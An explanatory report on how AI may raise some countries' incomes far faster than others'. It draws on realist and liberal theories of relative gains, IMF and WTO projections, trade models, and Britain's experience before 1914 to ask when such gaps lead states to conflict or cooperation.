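# Uneven national gains from AI-driven specialization, and when they lead to conflict or cooperation between states

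## Why a country can gain and still feel it has lost

Artificial intelligence (AI) may make most countries richer, but a few much faster than the rest. Scholars of international relations have long studied how governments react to such gaps, and they distinguish between absolute and relative gains. An absolute gain is how much better off a country is than it was before, whatever happens to others. A relative gain is how much a country's position improves compared with another country's. All the parties to an agreement can make absolute gains from it. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996), an article in *International Journal*, adds that an observer could in theory measure absolute gains objectively, while relative gains are harder to assess.

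Two countries cannot both gain relative to each other, so one can fall behind even while its people live better than they ever have. Some governments are untroubled by this. Others have turned down profitable trade, withheld technology from a partner or begun to arm. The question is why similar gaps produce such different reactions.

### Specialization, and what AI might do to it

Countries profit from one another mostly by specializing. Each makes more of some things than it needs and less of others, then trades. Under the principle of comparative advantage, a country does best by concentrating on whatever it gives up least to make, even if a partner makes everything more efficiently.

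Suppose one worker in country A can make six machine parts or three software modules a day, and one worker in country B can make two parts or two modules. A is more productive at both, but it gives up two parts for each module it makes, while B gives up only one. If one worker in A moves from software to parts and two workers in B move from parts to software, the two countries together make two more parts and one more module with the same labor. The price at which they trade determines who gets the extra output. Any price between one and two parts per module leaves both better off, but A gets almost all of the gain near one part, and B gets almost all of it near two. Comparative advantage ensures that there is a gain to share, but how the countries divide it depends on bargaining.

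Specialization could go much further than it has. This report uses "dispersed hyperspecialization", which is not an established term in economics or political science, for a pattern in which firms split production into narrow parts and each country performs only a few of them. The expectation that AI will lead to this is an inference from costs, not an observed trend. A firm contracts out pieces of a job to distant specialists when the savings exceed the cost of describing the pieces, finding people to do them, checking the results and fitting everything back together. AI could cut all of these costs. Machine translation lets a design office in Vietnam work for a client in Poland without a shared language. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, can write the specifications, follow up on deliveries and compare what arrives with what the client ordered. An AI system that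 can break a big task into small ones also makes it worthwhile to trade pieces of work that nobody traded before. A country might then earn much of its income from one step in drug testing and one class of sensor.

The same technology could just as well concentrate production in whichever country owns the software and the data centers, because software good enough to coordinate a hundred foreign specialists may be good enough to replace them. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht treats this as the main danger for the 193 countries without a developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. In his account, the leaders' advantage grows because capable models help build better ones and revenue buys more computing power. Access to the best models is also uncertain. In April 2026 the leading American developer Anthropic opened its strongest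 model to a short list of organizations, and the first version of the list included no company or government from outside the United States. Leicht still does not expect the other countries to become poor. They would keep growing at roughly the pace of the industrial age but fall behind the leading countries.

A government afraid of losing access to foreign AI and goods may instead pursue self-sufficiency, closing its market and building its own AI and substitutes for imports. If enough governments do this, states lose one of their main reasons to stay on good terms.

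Leicht recommends something between these two, close to dispersed hyperspecialization, for middle powers, which are countries with an advanced or large economy but no frontier AI developer. Leicht argues that they should specialize in the steps that AI cannot do without. The Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan makes the chips, and South Korea makes the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Germany, Italy and Japan have manufacturing skill, and India has biotech production. Leicht warns that no such position lasts forever, because equipment becomes obsolete and buyers find ways around a bottleneck.

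How a country fares in any of these worlds depends heavily on its transition capacity, meaning its ability to adopt AI widely and absorb the disruption through skills, infrastructure, institutions and support for those who lose. Two countries with access to the same models could therefore end up with very different gains. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares major inventions to changes in the environment. Railroads favored countries that happened to be rich in the ingredients of steel, and states that adapt their institutions to a new technology better than others gain relative power. Denmark already has one piece of this capacity, called "flexicurity". Employers can dismiss workers quickly, and the state provides high but temporary unemployment benefits and generous retraining. Leicht prefers this to laws that protect existing jobs.

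### One agreement, seen from both sides

Suppose two countries, whose economies each start at 100, open their markets to each other and adopt AI. The first has the greater transition capacity and grows to 160, while the second grows to 120. The second country has gained 20, but its share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to about 43%.

A government that looked only at absolute gains would sign such an agreement without much thought. Realists expect it to hesitate. Realism is the school of international relations that starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect one of them from another. The political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that anarchy turns states into what he called defensive positionalists: they care less about getting as much as they can than about keeping others from moving up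 at their expense. He put the idea into a formula:

utility = V − k(W − V)

V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k is the state's sensitivity to gaps, the weight it puts on its partner gaining more than it does. The state's utility from an agreement is V − k(W − V). For the second country, V is 20 and W is 60, so its utility is 20 − 40k. The agreement is worth the full 20 if k is zero and nothing if k is 0.5. If k is higher than that, the country refuses, even though accepting would make its people richer.

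The first country can save the agreement with a side payment, which transfers part of its larger gain to the second country. At k = 1 the second country's utility is −20. Each unit transferred raises its gain by one and narrows the gap by two, which adds three to its utility. A payment of about 7 out of the first country's 60 is therefore enough to keep the second country in the agreement.

| | Before | Agreement | Agreement with a side payment of 6.7 |
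|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 100 | 160 | 153.3 |
| Second country | 100 | 120 | 126.7 |
| Second country's share | 50% | 43% | 45% |
| Second country's utility at k = 1 | 0 | −20 | 0 |

The second country's share still falls in the last column, but the payment only has to make that loss of position acceptable. More generally, a country with sensitivity k accepts once it receives the fraction k/(1 + 2k) of the joint gain. That fraction is a quarter at k = 0.5, a third at k = 1, and always less than a half. Two countries that are both sensitive to gaps can therefore always find a division of the 80 that both accept, provided that the larger gainer can hand over part of its gain and the smaller one trusts it to keep paying. When a state refuses, an unmet condition may be as much the cause as a high k.

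The political scientist Robert Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that Grieco's formula is less strict than his prose. Grieco wrote that a state would decline, leave or sharply limit cooperation whenever it believed its partners would gain more. Yet if a state stands to gain 25 and its partner 60, and k, the state's sensitivity to the gap, is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. The result is positive, so the state accepts. Lieshout counted this as a defect, but the formula seems better than the prose, because there would be very little international trade if any gap in gains ruled out an agreement.

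Lieshout's other objection, that Grieco left out what happens to a state that refuses, matters more for AI. A state threatened with destruction will ally with a partner that gains far more from the alliance than it does, because the alternative is worse. Similarly, the threshold of 0.5 holds only if a refusal keeps both countries at 100. If the first country can find other partners and gain 40 without the second, refusal leaves the second country with no gain and the same gap of 40. Its utility is then −40k, which is lower than the 20 − 40k it gets by accepting, for any k. A country that cannot slow the leader by staying out therefore has no reason to refuse, even if it resents the terms.

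The gap between two countries can also be measured as a difference or as a share. If one country's output grows from 50 to 70 while another's grows from 200 to 240, the first has fallen 20 further behind by the formula, but its share of their joint output has risen from 20% to almost 23%. A government could truthfully report either result.

### What raises and lowers k

Grieco argued that k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, depends mainly on its relationship with the other state. A state minds a gap more when its partner is a long-time adversary rather than a long-time ally, and when its own power is already declining. The value of k stays above zero even between allies, because an ally may not remain one.

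In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Robert Powell (1991) objected to treating concern for relative gains as part of what states want. Miller's (2024) essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains the objection with an analogy from economics. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm in a crowded market both want profit, and they attribute the difference in their behavior to the market. Powell likewise assumed that states want their own well-being and attributed their concern for relative gains to the constraints they face, above all whether they can use force without unacceptable losses.

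The example can illustrate this point, though Powell's own model has a different form. Suppose that the two countries may fight after their agreement, that the winner takes everything, and that each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its wealth. At 160 against 120, the first country wins with probability 0.64. If fighting costs each side 10, war is worth 0.64 × 280 − 10, or about 169, to the first country. That is more than the 160 it has, so it attacks. The second country can then expect about 91, less than the 100 it started with, so it should have refused the agreement even if it cared only about its own wealth. Without the agreement, neither side would have attacked, because an even chance of winning 200 at a cost of 10 is worth only 90. If war instead costs each side 30, it is worth only about 149 to the first country, so the first country does not attack and the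 second keeps its 120.

In this account, k is an effect of the conditions states face. It rises when using force takes few resources and gains add to military strength, and it falls when gains do not add to that strength. A country can also bear military expenses without a war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states that are unsure of one another's territorial aims. A state that arms to deter a neighbor has less reason to value the existing peace, which makes the neighbor less secure. If the second country has to spend 15 of its 20 on weapons, the agreement was a poor one.

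*Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* argues that all gains from trade can eventually become military power, but that some take far longer than others. *Trade in War* applies this to countries already fighting each other. A government has good reason to ban trade in a product if the enemy can quickly turn it to military use and the ban would cost little revenue. It has reason to keep trading if the enemy would need a long time or the lost revenue would do lasting damage. Speed also matters in peacetime, because what a state gains today can strengthen its bargaining position later, as Fearon (1997) observed in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so a declining one may prefer to fight now. Scholars call this the commitment problem.

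Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, granted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but found that the effect weakens as more join the competition. If the second country in the example compares its gain with the average of all the others, and a third country takes no part and gains nothing, the others gain 30 on average. The gap shrinks to 10, and the second country refuses only if k exceeds 2. With four or more countries in all, no value of k makes it refuse, because it has fallen behind one partner but moved ahead of every country that stayed out.

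That reassurance no longer holds if the first country makes the same deal with every other country. In a world of ten countries, it would gain 540 while its nine partners gained 20 each, leaving them all far behind. No partner could improve its position by refusing alone, so they would have to act together. This is close to the periphery that Leicht describes, and a single country's k has little bearing on it. Snidal himself allowed that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states are the most central. This describes AI fairly well, since the United States and China are so far ahead of the rest.

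In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions. Their explanations are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Old enmities shape whom a government fears, the expected losses from using force determine whether that fear is justified, and the number of other partners determines what refusing to cooperate would achieve.

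### The liberal reply

Liberals, in this debate, are scholars who think cooperation under anarchy is common and that states usually act on their absolute gains. The notes to Grieco's article quote several of them, including Ernst Haas, who studied European integration. Haas wrote that the argument in western Europe was turning from each country's slice to "the means for increasing the overall size of the pastry".

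Liberals' favorite model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Miller's version, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, he loses nothing and the other loses 10. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect. Over three rounds, each loses 15 instead of the 3 they would have lost by cooperating. Liberals conclude that states have reason to cooperate if they expect to keep meeting with no known last round. They add that international institutions help by supplying information and making promises easier to believe. Snidal supports their case by arguing that caring about relative gains makes much less difference if the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma.

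Miller criticizes both camps. He argues that if one player can eliminate the other, there may be no second round, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. States also have to divide the goods worth fighting over, such as territory or market access, so more for one means less for the other. When India and China reaffirmed the existing line on their disputed border in 1993, goodwill followed, but the agreement was a loss for India compared with what it wanted. This argument holds for a border but is weaker for an economy, where the total depends on whether the parties agree at all. In the example, a larger share of the 80 for one party means a smaller share for the other, but the 80 exists only if they agree.

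The evidence on ordinary commerce mostly favors the liberals. *Sleeping with the Enemy* traced trade between seven pairs of warring countries in the period since 1870 and found that in most cases war had no significant effect on it. The sample is small, and the result doesn't show which goods the enemies kept selling each other. Still, if states kept trading with countries they were fighting, fear of a partner's larger gain is unlikely to govern peacetime trade in general. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, predicted that such fears would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. He reasoned that when there are several great powers and alliances shift, a state gains little safety by cutting trade with one of them, and that economic conflict may itself make an enemy more dangerous. His prediction relies on there being several powers, so it would be weaker in a contest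 between two.

*Motivations for choice* found that how people weigh relative gains against absolute ones depends on their beliefs, their opponent and the situation, and that they often aim for an equitable split. Most states probably act on absolute gains in most of their dealings with each other. Relative gains matter more mainly when one state fears the other and the gains could soon be used in a war, as with some goods in the AI economy.

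### Six questions to ask of any gap

The theory leaves several questions to answer about any two countries whose gains differ, such as Britain and Germany before 1914, the United States and Japan in the 1980s, or the United States and China now.

1. How much did each side gain? The answer needs both the absolute figures and the change in relative position, because either one alone can mislead.
2. How did governments and the public perceive the gap? They may compare themselves with a rival, with their own past or with what they had hoped for, and they may get the numbers wrong.
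3. Could either side turn its gains into force, and at what cost? Powell's argument makes this the question that separates a dangerous gap from an irritating one.
4. What did each side need from the other? A country may hold a chokepoint, a step in production controlled by so few suppliers that withholding it hurts everyone downstream. If the need runs both ways, a symbiotic order is possible, one in which states keep cooperating because each needs what the others do. If it runs one way, the needier side has little to bargain with.
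5. How fast did positions shift? A slow change gives workers time to retrain and governments time to renegotiate. A fast one can make a declining state feel that its best moment to act is now.
6. What arrangement, if any, shared the gains? It might be a side payment, a quota or joint control of an industry. Whatever the form, the country receiving a share needs some reason to believe that the payments will continue after the balance has moved further against it.

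## Who is projected to gain from AI, and by how much

Nobody can yet measure how much AI has added to each country's income, so estimates of each country's gains rest mostly on projections. The two most detailed sets come from economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization (WTO). In both sets, every group of countries ends up richer with AI than without it. They differ on whether the poorest countries gain the least or could gain the most, because the economists made different assumptions about transition capacity.

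### How the IMF estimate works

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, describe each country by three numbers. Exposure is the share of its workers in occupations that AI could affect heavily, whether it helps those workers or replaces them. Preparedness is a score from 0 to 1 for digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, and it is the nearest thing there is to a measurement of transition capacity. Access is 1 if the country can get the chips, data and infrastructure that AI requires, and less if it cannot. Relative to the United States, a country's gain in productivity is then

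gain = US gain × (preparedness / US preparedness) × (exposure / US exposure) × access

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labor and capital. The projected gain is a product of terms that include preparedness and exposure, so being weak on two terms is much worse than being weak on one. Low-income countries score 0.35 on preparedness, against 0.77 for the United States. Their exposure, weighted by each sector's share of output, is about 0.39, against 0.66. Multiplying the two ratios gives 27%, so where the United States gains 4.3% in productivity, low-income countries gain a little over 1%.

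Cerutti and colleagues put these productivity gains into a model of the world economy in which firms respond by investing more and part of the benefit spreads abroad through supply chains. These effects probably explain why the gap in output is narrower than the gap in productivity. After ten years, output is 5.4% higher in the United States and 2.7% higher in low-income countries than it would otherwise have been.

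The projected gains all scale with the figure for the United States, and economists' estimates of that figure differ by a factor of ten. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI can affect 20% of tasks, that using it is profitable in 23% of those, and that it then saves 27% of the labor cost. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the same three numbers at 60%, 50% and 40%. Multiplying each set together, and then by labor's share of costs (about 57%, inferred from their results), gives a ten-year productivity gain of 0.7% for Acemoglu and 6.8% for Aghion and Bunel. Cerutti and colleagues modeled a low case of 1.5% and a high case of 4.3%. The 40% saving comes from experiments published in 2023, so even the highest estimate reflects the tools of that time. The ranking of countries is therefore more informative than the size of the gains.

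### A smaller share of a larger total

The working paper gives each region's share of world output, so it is possible to work out where the high case would leave everyone.

| Region | Share of world output before | Gain from AI after ten years | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1% | 5.4% | 25.4% |
| EU and Switzerland | 18.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| Other advanced economies | 17.4% | 4.7% | 17.5% |
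| China | 16.8% | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 8.5% | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 7.1% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| Rest of the world | 5.5% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Low-income countries | 1.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Every region gains in absolute terms, but five of the eight lose share of world output. One of the five, low-income countries, loses too little to show in the table. China produces 3.5% more, but its share falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. By Grieco's formula, China would still prefer this outcome to a world without AI unless its k were above about 0.77.

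These shifts are tiny. If China's economy grew two percentage points faster than the world average for one year, its share would rise by about three times as much as AI lowers it in ten years. Larger gains from AI would not change the shares much by themselves. If every gain in the table were ten times as large, the American share would rise to about 27% and the Chinese share would fall to about 16%. For some countries to pull far ahead, the gap has to widen over time. This method rules that out because it fixes each country's productivity gain as a constant fraction of the American one.

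### What catching up would be worth

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* simulates a world economy up to 2040 in which AI takes over some tasks from workers, raises productivity in those tasks and makes trade cheaper. The "divergence" scenario keeps today's differences in digital infrastructure. In "policy catch-up", lagging countries close half of the infrastructure gap. In "technology catch-up", they also move toward the productivity of the best-performing region in the tasks that AI does.

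| Gain in output by 2040 | Low-income | Middle-income | High-income | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 7.6% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 12.0% |
| Policy catch-up | 11.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Technology catch-up | 15.3% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 13.2% |

Low-income countries go from gaining the least to gaining the most. The table shows how much they would gain by catching up, but it is not evidence that they will.

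High-income countries are projected to gain slightly more when poorer countries use AI better. Their gain rises from 12.2% to 12.4% between the two catch-up scenarios, which differ only in how well poorer countries use AI. These countries gain more still under divergence, but this does not show that progress in poorer countries reduces high-income countries' gains, because AI helps high-skilled workers most in that scenario and medium-skilled workers most in the other two.

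The WTO economists also modelled a scenario in which countries catch up in producing AI services, and it added very little to any country's gains. Countries can import AI services, and the sector would make up only about 2% of world output by 2040, so a country's gains depend far more on how well it uses AI than on whether it produces AI services.

The same simulations show some tendency toward dispersed hyperspecialization. World trade grows by 34 to 37%, and about half of that growth comes from lower trade costs. The assumed savings include 30% on regulatory paperwork and about 25% on translation. These figures for savings come from a survey of only 158 firms, many of which were guessing about the future. Some firmer evidence comes from eBay, where American exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17.5% when the site introduced machine translation. But the simulations also show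 concentration, with a few regions producing most of the AI services that everyone else buys.

WTO economists were still presenting the same projections in May 2026, in *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all*. An IMF outlook update estimated that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term, according to *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A more recent IMF figure is up to 0.5, according to *How AI could boost global growth* in the Financial Express. The high case of Cerutti and colleagues works out to about 0.4 a year, and the WTO's projections to about 0.8.

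There is now evidence from 2026 on which countries gain first. Straight Arrow's *Will AI drive a global boom or a bust?* reports that the four largest net exporters of AI hardware, Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia, all grew faster than expected in the first quarter. South Korea grew at 7.5%, about four times what the IMF had projected in April. World trade in the goods that go into AI rose from $2.3 trillion in 2023 to $4.18 trillion in 2025, according to WTO economists. Thailand scores only 0.54 on preparedness, so it is gaining more from selling AI hardware than from being unusually ready to use AI, and such gains would shrink if AI investment did. For now, these gains go to a few countries. The Citizen's *AI boom fuelling global growth but widening economic divide, IMF warns* reports that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called AI "a key driver of countries'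 relative fortunes" and said that it was bypassing most economies.

### Who is ready

If transition capacity decides whether the poorest countries rank at the top or the bottom of the WTO's table, current measurements suggest they will rank at the bottom. On the IMF's preparedness index, Singapore scores 0.80, Denmark 0.78, the United States 0.77, China 0.64, India 0.49 and Nigeria 0.34. According to the WTO, about 30% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 5% in low-income countries. In the WTO's survey, two-thirds of firms in high-income countries and fewer than a third in low-income countries used AI.

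China is well prepared for AI, but its exposure is low because manufacturing makes up so much of its economy. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate China's gains, since they count exposed workers and would miss gains that come through robots.

Computing capacity is even more uneven, and investment is a rough guide to it. Patterson (2026), in *AI's Economic Winners*, cites an estimate that private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, against $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom and $9.3 billion in China, where the state also spends heavily. A country without its own computing capacity can rent it abroad if the owners are willing. Cerutti and colleagues modeled a halving of access for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China. Those countries' gains fell by about one percentage point on average, a third or more of what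 they would otherwise have gained. In the model, raising each country's preparedness to the level of the best in its group narrowed the gap with the rich countries but did not close it.

Access to AI is also not enough. The price of using some frontier models has dropped by more than 99%, according to *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note on a workshop of economists and AI experts, but participants still expected regulation, habit and lack of trust to slow adoption. They also worried about whether governments could cushion the change. If AI displaces workers, governments collect less in taxes on wages just when more people need support, and those workers lose insurance tied to their jobs. Weak support could matter a good deal, because the gains within each country look very uneven. In the WTO's divergence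 scenario, capital income rises by 17.6% and medium-skilled workers' income by 2.8%. If the AI sector grew faster than assumed, the real wages of medium- and high-skilled workers would fall.

Industry-level evidence is consistent with the IMF's ranking. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues studied 16 industries in 56 economies and found that generative AI probably helps advanced economies more than emerging ones in the short run. They explain in their summary, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, that emerging economies have more of their production in industries that AI affects little and are less prepared for AI.

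Patterson adds that the United States and China, which lead in frontier models, will not necessarily benefit most. A country's labor market, public finances and willingness to accept AI may matter as much. Denmark and Singapore fit that argument, since both score higher on preparedness than the United States, though neither has a frontier developer.

### The exporters of office work

India, which exports IT services, and the Philippines, which runs call centers for foreign companies, have preparedness scores of 0.49 and 0.50. The WTO lists transcription, translation and customer support among the tasks that are increasingly easy to automate, and services like these have been one of the more promising ways for poorer countries to develop.

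In the IMF formula, greater exposure to AI means a larger gain, because exposure measures the share of work in jobs where AI can raise output. But those jobs can include answering phones at a Manila firm for an American bank, which may no longer need to buy that service. The model of Cerutti and colleagues cannot show this loss because it treats administrative and support services, the statistical category that includes call centers, as non-traded.

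Suppose a country's sales of such services abroad equal 6% of its output, and AI halves their price. The country would lose income equal to roughly 3% of its output, as much as the whole gain projected for emerging Asia. If the sales equal 2% of output, it would lose about 1% and still gain overall. The loss would be smaller if the workers found other jobs quickly, and larger if the foreign customers stopped buying altogether.

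Countries such as Kenya and India could also gain. AI tools that translate and handle routine steps may let an accountant in Nairobi or Hyderabad compete for work that used to go to an accountant in London. WTO economists project that trade in services delivered over the internet will grow by about 40%, more than any other category. But that category includes AI services, so part of the growth would go to countries whose software replaces call centers.

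### When a partner's progress makes a country poorer

A country can lose when its customers become better at making what it sells. The economist Paul Samuelson worked through an example in a 2004 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He imagined a world with 100 American workers, 1,000 Chinese workers and two goods, where everyone spends half of their income on each good. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2, while a Chinese worker can make 0.05 or 0.2.

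Without trade, each country splits its workers evenly between the two goods. The United States makes 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, and China makes 25 and 100. With trade, the United States makes only good 1 and China makes only good 2, 200 units each. They trade one for one, so each country consumes 100 units of both goods. For people who spend equally on two goods, the square root of the product of the two quantities is a reasonable measure of real income. By that measure, trade raises real income from 50 to 100 in both countries.

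Then China learns to make the American export, and a Chinese worker's output of good 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.8. Making one more unit of good 1 now means giving up a quarter of a unit of good 2 in both countries. Neither country has a comparative advantage any more, so neither gains from trade. The United States goes back to making 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, and China makes 400 and 100.

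| | US real income | Chinese real income |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 | 50 |
| Trade | 100 | 100 |
| Trade, after China improves fourfold at its own export | 200 | 200 |
| After China learns to make the American export | 50 | 200 |

The third row shows that a country often benefits when its trading partner becomes more productive. If China gets better at making what it already exports, its goods become cheaper and the United States gains as much as China does. A partner's progress harms the other country only when the partner gets better at making what that country exports.

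A tariff would not help the United States in the last row, because its income of 50 is what it can earn on its own. A side payment from China would help, because the two countries' combined income has risen from 200 to 250. China could pay the United States 50, restoring its income to 100, and keep 150. The example is extreme because China's improvement is sixteenfold, just large enough to end trade. With a smaller improvement, the United States would lose only part of its gains from trade.

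If Samuelson's example is applied to call centers, the Philippines replaces the United States as the exporter, and its customers gain the new skill through AI. With Samuelson's numbers, the exporter would have to double its productivity in everything to recover. AI will raise Philippine productivity too, but the gains projected above are in the single digits or low teens in percentage terms.

Everyone gains from trade in the sense that it leaves no country worse off than it would be on its own, but a country doesn't always benefit when another one advances.

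The mathematician Ralph Gomory and the economist William Baumol took the argument further in *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests* (2000) by looking at industries such as aircraft, in which large producers have lower costs and a newcomer must spend heavily before it can compete. A country that has such an industry tends to keep it, even if another country could do the work equally well. The world's industries can therefore be divided among countries in many stable ways, some of which suit one country much better than another.

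The numbers below are invented to illustrate the pattern they found. If s is one country's share of world income, world income is 300 + 1,600 × s × (1 − s). It is highest when the two countries have equal shares, because each then makes a wide range of things efficiently.

| Second country's share | World income | First country's income | Second country's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 300 | 0 |
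| 10% | 444 | 400 | 44 |
| 25% | 600 | 450 | 150 |
| 50% | 700 | 350 | 350 |
| 75% | 600 | 150 | 450 |

While the second country is very poor, its development helps both countries. Once its share passes 25%, further increases reduce the first country's income, even though total world income keeps rising until the two are level. This conflict lasts until the second country's share reaches 75%, after which both would lose from a further shift. A rich country should therefore welcome AI-driven growth in Kenya or Bangladesh, which is consistent with the WTO simulations, where high-income countries gain slightly when poorer ones catch up. It has more to lose from a partner that is already close to it in size and is entering the same industries.

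### Whether an early lead lasts

Gomory and Baumol's argument depends on industries staying where they are. AI might be unusually likely to do so if, as Leicht argues, a lead in it is self-reinforcing. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models two blocs competing in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human work. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have.

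Better AI leads to wider use, wider use teaches developers how to improve the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Imitation and the slowness of building up capital work against the leader. If the reinforcing effects are stronger, the gap keeps growing and the follower gradually loses the ability to compete, which Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage.

A simplified version with made-up rates shows how the same starting gap can shrink or grow, depending on whether imitation outpaces the leader's advantages. Suppose imitation closes 20% of the gap each year. If the leader's advantages add back 15%, the gap shrinks by 5% a year and halves in about 14 years. If they add 25%, the gap grows by 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years.

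Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and both outcomes appeared. AI that speeds up AI research is the fastest route to dominance, but learning from widespread use or reinvesting the profits can also be enough. A country that has fallen behind can delay or prevent the slower kinds of dominance by investing or otherwise intervening while the gap is small, but very little helps once AI is rapidly improving itself.

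The simulations can't show how likely any of this is. Sytsma assumed that AGI replaces human labor perfectly and works reliably under its owners' control. The model has only one good, so the blocs can't specialize, and it leaves out the mutual dependence that might restrain a leader or protect a follower.

Harvard economist Jason Furman expects imitation to win in most of the economy. In *Who'll win AI race?*, a 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette, he compares frontier models to ever-faster cars. A top speed of 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers, but most people do just as well with a car that reaches 100. Social networks and search engines favored a single winner because each new user made them more useful to the others, but people can switch between AI systems fairly easily. Furman also thinks it is almost impossible to stop knowledge about AI from spreading, so he expects the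 United States and China to keep copying each other.

The WTO's finding that producing AI adds little to a country's gains supports this view. Furman's argument is weaker against Sytsma's fastest route, because even if customers can switch easily, a leading laboratory's AI might speed up the laboratory's own research so much that imitators could not catch up.

Furman makes two exceptions. One is the stock market, where being first determines who becomes very rich. The other is cybersecurity, military technology and espionage, where the second-best system may not work. In these security fields, a country's gain depends on how its AI compares with its rival's. A country could therefore share fully in AI's economic benefits and still have reason to fear being second.

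## Britain overtaken by Germany and the United States before 1914

Between 1880 and 1913 Britain grew richer, but its trading partners the United States and Germany overtook it in industry. Britain settled its disputes with the United States and went to war with Germany.

### A smaller share of a much larger industry

The economic historian Paul Bairoch published the standard estimates in 1982. The historian Paul Kennedy reprinted them in a 1987 book, and the blogger kwharbaugh (2005) copied Kennedy's tables in *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. The per-person figures appear in a Macmillan textbook. In the last four columns below, Britain's level in 1900 is 100.

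| | Share of world manufacturing, 1880 | 1913 | Industrial output, 1880 | 1913 | Industrial output per head, 1880 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9% | 13.6% | 73 | 127 | 87 | 115 |
| United States | 14.7% | 32.0% | 47 | 298 | 38 | 126 |
| Germany | 8.5% | 14.8% | 27 | 138 | 25 | 85 |
| Russia | 7.6% | 8.2% | 25 | 77 | 10 | 20 |

British industrial output grew by 74% from 1880 to 1913, but world industrial output almost tripled, so Britain's share fell by two-fifths. About half of the British increase came from population growth, since output per head rose by only 32%.

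The United States passed Britain in both total output and output per head, while Germany passed it only in total output. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts finds that by 1913 Germany had narrowed the gap in income per person and taken the lead in industrial productivity. But Broadberry (2007) finds that productivity in British and German manufacturing was broadly similar throughout the period, so Germany's lead may have come mostly from its size.

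Britain's output index rose by 54 points, Germany's by 111 and America's by 251. Under Grieco's formula, Britain would have preferred this outcome to no growth in any of the three countries as long as k, its sensitivity to gaps in gains, was below 0.95 toward Germany and below 0.27 toward the United States. If Britain had weighed both gaps equally, the formula implies that it should have minded American growth far more than German growth, but its enemy in 1914 was Germany.

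### How the United States pulled ahead

In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview by Schneider, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies matter more to a country's rise than dominance of the newest industries. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses across much of the economy and pays off only when many industries change the way they work. Dominance of the newest industries, a common explanation of why countries rise, would favor Germany, whose chemical firms led the world.

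Electricity is the usual example of a technology that raises productivity slowly. Factories once ran all their machines from a central steam engine, through shafts and belts. Electric power raised productivity only after other firms had built power stations and better turbines, and factory owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the work. Changes like these often take four or five decades. A country therefore gains more from having many competent engineers, who can fit the technology to one workshop after another, than from having the inventor.

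For the decades before 1914, Ding points to interchangeable manufacturing, or making parts so nearly identical that any one will fit any machine of its type. American firms used the method to make sewing machines, bicycles and much else. Other countries had better research centers, but the United States had closer links between researchers, entrepreneurs and working engineers, partly because its land-grant universities taught practical mechanical engineering all over the country. Ding explains Britain's earlier rise in the same way, crediting James Watt less than the high average technical skill of the people who installed and ran iron machinery.

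Bairoch's figures fit this argument only in part. Between 1880 and 1913 industrial output per head grew 3.3 times in the United States and 3.4 times in Germany. America's much larger total came from its higher starting point and from its population, which nearly doubled while Germany's grew by half. Immigration, cheap land, coal, iron ore and a huge home market behind a tariff wall probably explain much of that. Ding's theory is about efficiency across the whole economy, which manufacturing figures don't measure, so they don't refute it. But they suggest that the theory is better at explaining how the United States became more productive than Britain than why the American economy became so large.

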